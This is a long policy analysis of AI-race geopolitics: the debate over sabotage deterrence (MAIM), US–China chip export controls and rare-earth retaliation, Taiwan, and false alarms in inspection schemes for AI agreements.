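Spies and satellites can find large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chip counts are a poor guide to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much as more chips. Senior American officials from two administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for an intelligence service to understand it in time, or come from one of a dozen companies working at many sites. Spying also creates tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too.

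Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would cause trouble in any AI race, and that most AI companies' security is lax enough for well-resourced states to get information out of them already. The second point answers part of the objection, since a state with access to a company's internal files can do without inspectors for a while. But it makes deterrence depend on bad security. Delaney accepts this in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, and suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity.

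Even a state with good information has to decide when to act. Hendrycks has proposed, as one example of a line that would trigger sabotage, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country could approach any such line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. This is already a practical problem, because AI systems now help to build their successors and it is hard to say when that help becomes fully automated research.

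Abecassis also fears that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that if these are wrong, inspections would let states enforce an earlier line. They add that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

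That example also supports the opposing argument, since Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American warning from 2018 as a reason for China not to launch a cyberattack on American AI projects. Vague lines probably also work better when a rival has little need to go near them. A government can easily refrain from blacking out a foreign city, but companies improve their AI systems every week and would constantly be testing where the line was.

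### Disabling the project for long enough

Destroying one data centre may not stop a project, since developers can resume an interrupted training run elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could spread the work across many sites or put it underground. Subtler sabotage may achieve even less, because engineers watch training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI's essay notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

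Physical attacks would do more damage, but they may be impractical between great powers. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an earlier argument by him and two colleagues at the research institute RAND that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that American commanders probably could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead.

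Hendrycks and Khoja counter that frontier AI is highly concentrated. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily hide them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take money and time that its owner would rather spend on research.

How long a delay sabotage needs to cause depends on what the attacker wants. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025, so a six-month delay might preserve the balance of power by letting the weaker side catch up. But it would do little for supporters of a long slowdown, who want to keep superintelligence from being built within a few years. Sabotage would also become less effective over time. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a training run that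 costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide the smaller run much more easily.

### Preferring restraint to sabotage

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the original RAND critique, questioned whether even a believable threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government loses its AI programme whether it stops the work itself or rivals destroy it, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

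But the two outcomes are not equally bad for every kind of sabotage. Missile strikes would destroy a country's buildings and chips, perhaps kill some of its people, and might start a war. A country that holds back avoids these losses and can keep using the AI it already has, so restraint is clearly better in that case. A spoiled training run, on the other hand, might delay a project by a few weeks, which most governments would accept for a chance at dominance. So the attacks that a state would readily carry out are too mild to deter, and it would hesitate to carry out the ones severe enough to work. MIRI's essay similarly concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to include wider punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

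Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful if a rival continued its AI project despite the threats. Mild sabotage would show that others were serious. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might avoid the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, if it knew that these would bring the harshest response. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its intentions would at least be clear. They doubt that any government would go ahead under these conditions. Delaney argues that the United States has another reason to accept restraint, because if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to slow its own AI development in return.

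### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAD kept the peace, as far as it did, because each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Neither had much to gain by striking first, so neither had to act in a hurry. The RAND critics predicted that MAIM would instead create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that it reverses the logic of MAD, because it requires each side to be ready to attack before the other has used its weapon. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack, so its rivals would be under pressure to strike early.

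Wildeford and Delaney list further differences between nuclear attacks and AI sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, its source is usually obvious, and retaliation would almost certainly get through, but none of this is assured with AI sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard most of these comparisons as unhelpful. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because it works by disabling a project in advance, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who is responsible. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the list of differences, but they largely concede Mazarr's point, since pre-emption rewards whoever acts in time. The renewed war with Iran in 2026 has also made the comparison less reassuring.

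### When each side would rather strike first

An example with invented numbers shows how misjudgement could lead to an attack. Suppose that countries A and B have equally advanced AI projects, and that A counts domination by B as a loss of 100. A missile strike on B's data centres would halve B's chance of achieving dominance, but A counts the resulting risk of war as a loss of 20. If p is B's chance of achieving dominance without a strike, A expects to lose 100p by waiting and 20 + 50p by striking. Striking is better for A when p is above 40 percent, so A could attack by mistake if it overestimates p.

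Suppose the true chance is only 10 percent. If A knew this, it would expect to lose 10 by waiting and 25 by striking, so it would leave B alone. But A sees B buying huge numbers of chips. B wants them for a national cloud computing service, a case Arnold imagines in his essay. A mistakes the purchases for the start of a final push and puts the chance at 50 percent. It now expects to lose 50 by waiting and 45 by striking, so it attacks a project that posed little danger.

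The two countries could also fight even if neither believes the other is close enough to dominance to justify an attack. Suppose each puts the other's chance of dominance at 30 percent, so both would prefer to wait. A knows, however, that B may be overestimating A's project and planning a strike. That strike would hold A back while B carried on, raising B's chance of dominance to perhaps 60 percent. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B will strike, its estimate of B's chance of dominance rises to 45 percent. That is above the 40 percent threshold for attacking, so A would rather strike first. B can reason the same way. With these numbers, a one-in-three suspicion that the other side is about to strike is enough to reach the threshold.

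The threshold depends on how costly the attack is and how well it works:

| Type of attack | Cost to the attacker | Cut in the rival's chance of dominance | Worth making if that chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deniable cyberattack | 2 | One fifth | 10% |
| Missile strike on exposed data centres | 20 | One half | 40% |
| Missile strike on fortified data centres | 20 | One quarter | 80% |

When sabotage is easy, it is tempting even against a rival that is probably far from success. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping projects vulnerable, which makes the threat of sabotage more convincing. But as the last two rows show, it also lets a state justify an attack on weaker evidence. Better information helps in every row, because it keeps each side's estimate close to the truth.

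### War games and formal models

Players in war games have behaved roughly as the table suggests. Abecassis took part in two tabletop exercises, one based on the forecast *AI 2027*. He reports in MIRI's essay that the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped. He had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development, though he calls his sample limited.

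Other games have turned more violent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and other participants in an AI race. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had been growing. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so these games are better at showing how events could unfold than how likely those events are.

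RAND has also studied sabotage mathematically. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model each makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only once the model includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

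Root's result gives MAIM limited support. It suggests that the incentive to sabotage is real, but the players in the basic game sabotage each other, whereas deterrence is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. A separate RAND study found that the two countries could also face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to speed up development.

### A policy or a prediction?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as something that will happen and as something governments should support. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by Hendrycks and Schmidt, likewise predicts that MAIM will become the default and urges the United States to prepare for it. The risk of adopting MAIM depends on whether the prediction is right. If states would sabotage threatening projects anyway, agreeing on red lines and inspections should prevent some mistakes. But a government that adopts MAIM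 when states wouldn't otherwise resort to sabotage creates a new threat of war.

Critics at RAND called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect security officials to agree once they understand the stakes.

Delaney has estimated how likely the prediction is to come true, taking China as the country that feels threatened. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as predicted. They also imply a 17 percent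 chance that China's sabotage causes such a delay and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to end in war. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that the incentives alone are too weak to make MAIM inevitable.

Mazarr thinks the incentives are even weaker. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would force a government to choose between attack and defeat. Around early 2026, he saw little sign that American or Chinese leaders were thinking in these terms.

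In about early September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said US agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or military strikes to stop China from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written summary, said the think tank had suggested the strikes themselves. Stokes had only called for preparing for extreme cases, and a Chinese official could easily misread him in the same way.

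Researchers at RAND would rather make such attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that they disperse and fortify their data centres in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. In the example above, fortification raised the threshold for a missile strike from 40 to 80 percent, so it should prevent many mistaken attacks. It would also weaken any slowdown that relied on force, because a country whose data centres could survive an attack would have less to fear from breaking the limit.

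## Could restrictions on AI chips cause a crisis between the United States and China?

A government can also slow a rival's AI development without attacking anything, by restricting sales of chips to it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest any great power has come to enforcing an AI slowdown on another, so China's response is evidence of what enforcement without an attack might provoke.

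### How chip controls slow a rival

Under US export controls, anyone who wants to send a listed product to a restricted country must usually get a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which is why TSMC cannot freely make advanced AI chips for Chinese firms. Other controls keep China from buying the best chipmaking machines.

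A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train them, and it can serve fewer customers. It can also run fewer experiments, so it finds better training methods more slowly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, predicts that this disadvantage will grow as AI systems do more of the work of AI research. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

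But the United States' huge advantage in chips has so far produced only a small lead over China in models. In May 2026, Anthropic put that lead at several months or more, and blamed its small size on smuggling, rented chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Steinfeld (2025), in a law journal, doubted that the chip controls achieve their aims at all.

### Preserving a lead or sharing a limit

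Chip controls slow only China. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, describes the main question for American policy as how to keep China behind in key technologies for as long as possible. A Chinese official who read this would have little reason to think the controls were meant to make AI safer for everyone.

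A shared limit could affect the two countries differently, depending on what it restricts. Under a fixed ceiling, such as the limit on training compute in MIRI's draft agreement, the country that is behind can catch up until both reach the ceiling. A limit that holds both countries to the same rate of progress keeps the leader ahead for as long as it lasts. China would therefore probably prefer a ceiling, and the United States would give up more by accepting one.

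Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, explains that people who want speed limits on American AI also tend to want strict controls on China, because they think the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too. In their view, the controls provide time for safety work. But the controls would harm China whether or not American companies used that time for safety work.

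### The rules and accusations of late 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and sell computing time to Chinese developers over the internet. An American rule in force since 19 November closes much of this loophole. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

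The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American chip rules, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, these chips would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips from one data centre to train a modest model, but not one near the frontier.

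The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies using third countries to get round existing restrictions. It did not offer to relax the rule in return for limits on AI.

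American policy has changed direction several times. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then directed officials to review licence applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule on rented chips followed ten months later.

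The two governments also disagree about distillation. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique. Chip controls cannot stop distillation directly, because a company only needs access to another model's answers to do it. If American officials believe distillation is cancelling out their advantage in chips, they may tighten the chip controls further.

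### Retaliation through other supply chains

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It first required export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, and the dispute later spread to chips and blacklisted companies.

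| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much wider controls on rare earths, with new ones on industrial diamonds and battery technology |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
| June 2026 | The Pentagon blacklists Chinese companies | Imposes export controls on ten American firms, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials |
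| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027, then threatens countermeasures over the new rule |

Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the November 2025 suspensions as an exchange. China also agreed to issue general licences for exporting rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response to Pentagon blacklist* (Kok, 2026) describes China's June 2026 move as tit-for-tat. So far, both sides have limited their retaliation to trade and have been willing to give it up in negotiations.

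The next few months will test this pattern. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that Beijing had extended the truce by only two months while it negotiated a longer trade deal. A week later, the United States announced its rule on remote access. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days after these statements and talked warmly, but left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*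 (2026). The truce is due to expire about five weeks before data centres must have their licences.

If China fully restored its October export controls, it could stop production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). A shortage of consumer goods would be expensive but hardly catastrophic. Running short of military parts could be more dangerous, because American commanders might fear that their forces would weaken over the next year. The United States could then try to force China to resume exports, perhaps by cutting Chinese banks off from the dollar, and China would look for an equally painful way to retaliate.

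So far, fear of retaliation has mostly restrained Washington. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributed that year's softer controls to fear of trade disruption. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" between the United States and China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Rhodium Group expects the same fear to keep the United States from committing fully to either strict controls or open trade.

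This lowers the danger of a crisis but makes the controls less effective. It would also make a future treaty harder to enforce, because a member that wanted to sanction China for cheating would first have to accept losing Chinese minerals.

### Pressure on Taiwan

TSMC's most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, an island about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and might fight to defend it. A dispute over chips therefore involves the place where the two countries already seem most likely to go to war.

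Some Taiwanese politicians have called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China needs the factories' output and would hurt itself by attacking. Export controls weaken this protection by cutting China off from the most valuable chips while American companies keep buying them. If the factories stopped, the United States would lose much more AI capacity than China would. A Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough could slow it by disrupting shipments from Taiwan, even if China obtained no chips itself.

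China might not have to invade Taiwan to disrupt its chip production. Chinese coastguard ships could begin inspecting cargo bound for the island and describe this as customs enforcement. Chip factories need a steady supply of imported chemicals, spare parts and fuel, so even a partial blockade could reduce production within weeks. The United States would have to decide whether to escort merchant ships through the blockade, and a collision or a warning shot could start a battle between two nuclear powers.

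Chip controls alone probably would not lead China to move against Taiwan. Chhabra notes that China imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil. Most were ordinary chips that the controls don't cover, and China buys many of them from Taiwan, so it still has a reason to avoid a conflict that would cut off its supply, though a weaker one than before the controls. A blockade would also risk sanctions on the rest of China's trade. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, and more than four years of chip controls have not led it to blockade Taiwan. The controls probably matter most as an extra argument for Chinese leaders who already favour acting soon.

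The United States may also become less willing to protect Taiwan's chip factories. Chhabra notes that American-designed chips are now also made in the United States. As that production grows, a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, but some in Beijing might also conclude that Washington had less reason to fight. McFaul (2026) warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that separating the American and Chinese chip industries would itself hurt Taiwan.

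A shared limit on AI would not entirely avoid the problem of Taiwan. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, so the parties would have to agree on who has the authority to let inspectors into Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise.

### A closing window

A country may also take risks because it expects its position to get worse. If Chinese leaders thought that strict controls would soon leave China permanently behind, they might prefer a confrontation now to a weaker position later. The danger depends on whether an intelligence recursion would give the leading country a decisive advantage. Rhodium Group treats this as the central question in the dispute over controls. If the recursion's effects came gradually, China could keep trying to catch up.

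Rhodium Group has estimated how many times more computing capacity the United States would have than Chinese firms, counting the foreign chips those firms can use:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

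In three of the four cases, the gap is smaller in 2030 than in 2027, so China has a reason to be patient. China's position gets steadily worse only when strict controls are combined with slow Chinese production, which is also the case in which the controls slow China's AI the most. An American official who judged the policy only by the size of the gap would therefore call it a success when the risk of a desperate Chinese response was highest.

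### Trade expectations and the oil embargo of 1941

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether economic dependence leads to war depends on what leaders expect of future trade. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose it may fight while it is still strong. The theory therefore allows for both the usual liberal view, that trade prevents war by making war more economically damaging, and the view of many realists, that dependence makes states insecure.

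If p is the chance that a country keeps its access to a vital good, B the benefit if it does, and C the loss if it doesn't, then peace is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Suppose B is 40, C is 60, and leaders value a confrontation at −35. With an 80 percent chance of continued access, peace is worth 20, so they keep it. With a 20 percent chance, peace is worth −40, so they prefer to confront their rival. They prefer confrontation whenever the chance is below 25 percent.

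If a nuclear war were valued at −500, though, the same leaders would never choose it, since the worst peace costs them only 60. The argument works between nuclear powers only if C is enormous or leaders think they can keep the fighting limited. Belief in superintelligence could make C that large. If Chinese leaders thought that losing the AI race would leave them defenceless and set C at 1,000, they would prefer nuclear war whenever p fell below about 48 percent, provided that the war would stop the American project. American officials who justify strict controls by describing an AI lead as decisive may therefore be encouraging Chinese leaders to set C dangerously high.

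Copeland's best-known example is Japan, which bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In late July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets. Britain and the Dutch East Indies did the same, and Japan could no longer pay for most of its oil. The head of the naval staff told the emperor that reserves would last about two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and captured the oilfields of the East Indies early in 1942.

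Historians disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued that Roosevelt meant to keep selling some oil, and that officials turned the freeze into a complete embargo by refusing to release Japan's frozen money. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt wanted firm pressure, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. War might also have come without the embargo. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and on 2 July 1941, weeks before the freeze, its leaders agreed to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Copeland traces much of this expansion to older fears about trade. Others give more weight to militarism and to Japan's aims in China, which it would have had to abandon to get American oil back.

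On either account, the embargo affected the timing of the war, since falling oil reserves gave the Japanese navy a deadline. Chip restrictions do not create the same deadline, because the chips China already owns will keep working for years, while oil can be burned only once. China also makes its own chips, though they are worse and scarcer, whereas Japan had very little oil. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, which makes a negotiated settlement more likely than it was for Japan.

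Japan hoped to end its oil shortage by conquest, because it could capture oil wells and repair them. China could not expect to end a chip shortage that way, because an army that captured TSMC's factories would find it hard to run them without Dutch machines, foreign chemicals and the cooperation of Taiwanese engineers. China could only hope to impose the same shortage on the United States, which is a weaker motive for war unless China believes that an American breakthrough is close.

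The comparison is most useful as a warning that a president can lose control of a policy. If Anderson and Utley are right, officials applied much more pressure than their president intended. In November 2026, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new chip rule, while Trump publicly acknowledged tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department. China might struggle to tell whether a licence refusal reflected the president's decision or a dispute between departments.

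### Could controls make a crisis less likely?

Supporters of controls think a close race is more dangerous. Anthropic argues that when Chinese companies are just behind, American ones feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave time for precautions. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is well ahead.

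Keeping the most capable AI in fewer hands would also make a slowdown easier to organise, because a government would have fewer frontier developers to monitor and a country with few chips would need longer to break an agreement. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies have been less careful, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

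Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit commercially from the controls, but the reasoning does not depend on its motives. A larger lead probably reduces one kind of pressure, but its effect on AI safety depends on how the leader uses it, and the export rules don't require American companies to slow down. A longer lead could also frighten China more. A 24-month lead would give China a much stronger motive for the sabotage that MAIM predicts than a 6-month lead would.

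Opponents of tighter controls, such as Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, argue that they would only push China to become self-sufficient sooner, and that selling it chips keeps it dependent. Anthropic replies that China began its drive for self-sufficiency years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. By Copeland's reasoning, sales would calm China only if it expected them to continue, and it has little reason to expect that after so many policy reversals.

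### Threatening controls to obtain a mutual deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want to use this pressure to get an agreement. In their October 2026 article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they argue that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The most obvious way to throttle China would be to further restrict its access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

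This would let the United States use the controls to bargain rather than to keep its lead. It could even make China less fearful, because a threat with an acceptable way out leaves more hope than a permanent ban. In the formula, China could raise p by signing. The United States would have to offer terms that China preferred to the controls. An equal speed limit might not be enough because it would preserve the American lead, so the United States would probably have to let China catch up in some respects.

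China would also have to believe that the United States would tighten the controls if it refused and relax them if it agreed. The threat is hard to believe because Washington has repeatedly softened its controls under commercial and Chinese pressure. Congress is considering tougher controls, and a later president could restore whatever this one lifted, so a promise to relax them is hard to believe too. The United States has also already used some of its leverage by adopting the rule on remote access, without obtaining any limit on AI in return.

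If China still refused, the United States could back down, and its next threat would be less convincing. It could slow its own AI development alone and let China close the gap. Or it could carry out the threat. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. China would therefore feel the effect fairly soon, but it could retaliate at once by restricting rare earth exports. Each government might then hold out in the hope that the other's industries would suffer first.

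The talks would then have failed, China would have less reason to expect access to chips, and American companies would have no agreement requiring them to slow down. Chinese leaders might also take the threat as proof that the United States considered AI important enough to risk a trade war, and spend even more on catching up. The two governments would be more likely to avoid this if they made a small exchange that either could reverse, as they did with rare earths and the Affiliates Rule in 2025, before trying to limit frontier AI.

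## What happens if an inspection system wrongly reports cheating?

Sanctions, sabotage and treaties all depend on one government knowing what another is doing with its chips. Sooner or later an inspector, a satellite analyst or an automatic monitor will report a violation that never happened. Under MIRI's draft agreement, such a report could lead to a challenge inspection within a week or, if the accuser thought the danger urgent, to an attack. The risk depends on how often false alarms occur and whether governments can learn the truth before they act.

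### What inspectors could mistake for a violation

A summary of verification research by MIRI explains that governments would want to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, propose six largely independent ways to find out: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Satellite images and sales records would supplement these. Innocent activity can trigger most of them:

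| Method | Sign of a possible violation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from every declared site | Broken, resold or badly recorded chips |
| Satellite images | Heavy cooling equipment on a small building | A cryptocurrency mine or an industrial plant |
| Electricity records | High demand that hardly changes from day to night | A smelter, paper mill, chip factory or hospital |
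| Power meters at a data centre | A regular rhythm typical of training | Bulk testing of a finished model |
| Rerunning declared work | Results that don't match the operator's | Rounding differences between chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Evasive answers or an accusation | Nerves, trade secrets, a grudge or hope of a reward |

Chip counts would start with a large gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of these might be in a secret cluster, and others might belong to small firms that nobody has asked.

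Nuclear inspectors know this problem well. In 2003 Japan admitted that its Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kilograms less plutonium than its records implied, enough for about 25 bombs. The government later attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of production, and few people suspected a secret weapons programme. A country that found a similar gap in a rival's accounts might be less willing to accept an innocent explanation.

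Satellites and electricity records are better at finding big sites than at identifying them. A 10-megawatt AI data centre might fit on 2,000 square metres and still need cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have these. A data centre with a tenth of that computing capacity would need only the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and its electricity use would not stand out either. Even the largest electricity users include many innocent sites, among them 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

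A visit can usually settle whether a suspected site is a data centre. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone standing inside a large data centre can tell what it is, and they suggest inspectors might visit aluminium smelters to rule them out. Determining what the chips in a known data centre are doing is much harder.

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the datacentre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training by operators who were not trying to hide it, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

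The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute stretch of data. A day contains 288 stretches, so one innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms daily if inspectors acted on every flagged stretch. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines evidence from many stretches, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity. At that rate, 1,000 monitored sites would still produce one or two false alarms a day if inspectors restarted the test every morning. They could let the test run for months instead, but they would then take longer to detect a violation that began after a long innocent record.

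The real false-alarm rate could be higher, because the innocent sites in the simulation only answered users' requests and ran several small training jobs. Other kinds of work can also produce the rhythm that the method detects. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk testing of models, servers that only read users' prompts, and repetitive computing unrelated to AI. They measured one real chip, and its power-management system produced a slow oscillation whenever the workload varied. A verifier could ignore a list of such harmless signals, but a cheat would then know which rhythm to imitate.

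Rerunning a sample of the declared work would give stronger evidence. If an operator says a model produced a certain answer, inspectors can run the model again on a computer they trust. But the same model can give different answers to the same question, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, or because other users' requests affect how the model handles this one. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of mismatches and a remedy for each, such as using whole-number arithmetic. Most of the remedies require the operator to prepare in advance, so an honest operator that had not done so could appear to be lying.

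Interviews depend on judging whether people are telling the truth. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical case in which lie detectors are used to screen 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees. Whistleblowers can be mistaken or dishonest too, and Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could encourage invented accusations. They suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim.

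### Why most alarms could be false

If violations are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, and one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. Over a year, their test has a 95 percent chance of detecting the violator and a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm at any given innocent site.

The 999 innocent sites produce about ten false alarms a year, and the violator produces 0.95 true ones on average. The chance that a given alarm is true is therefore:

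0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9 percent

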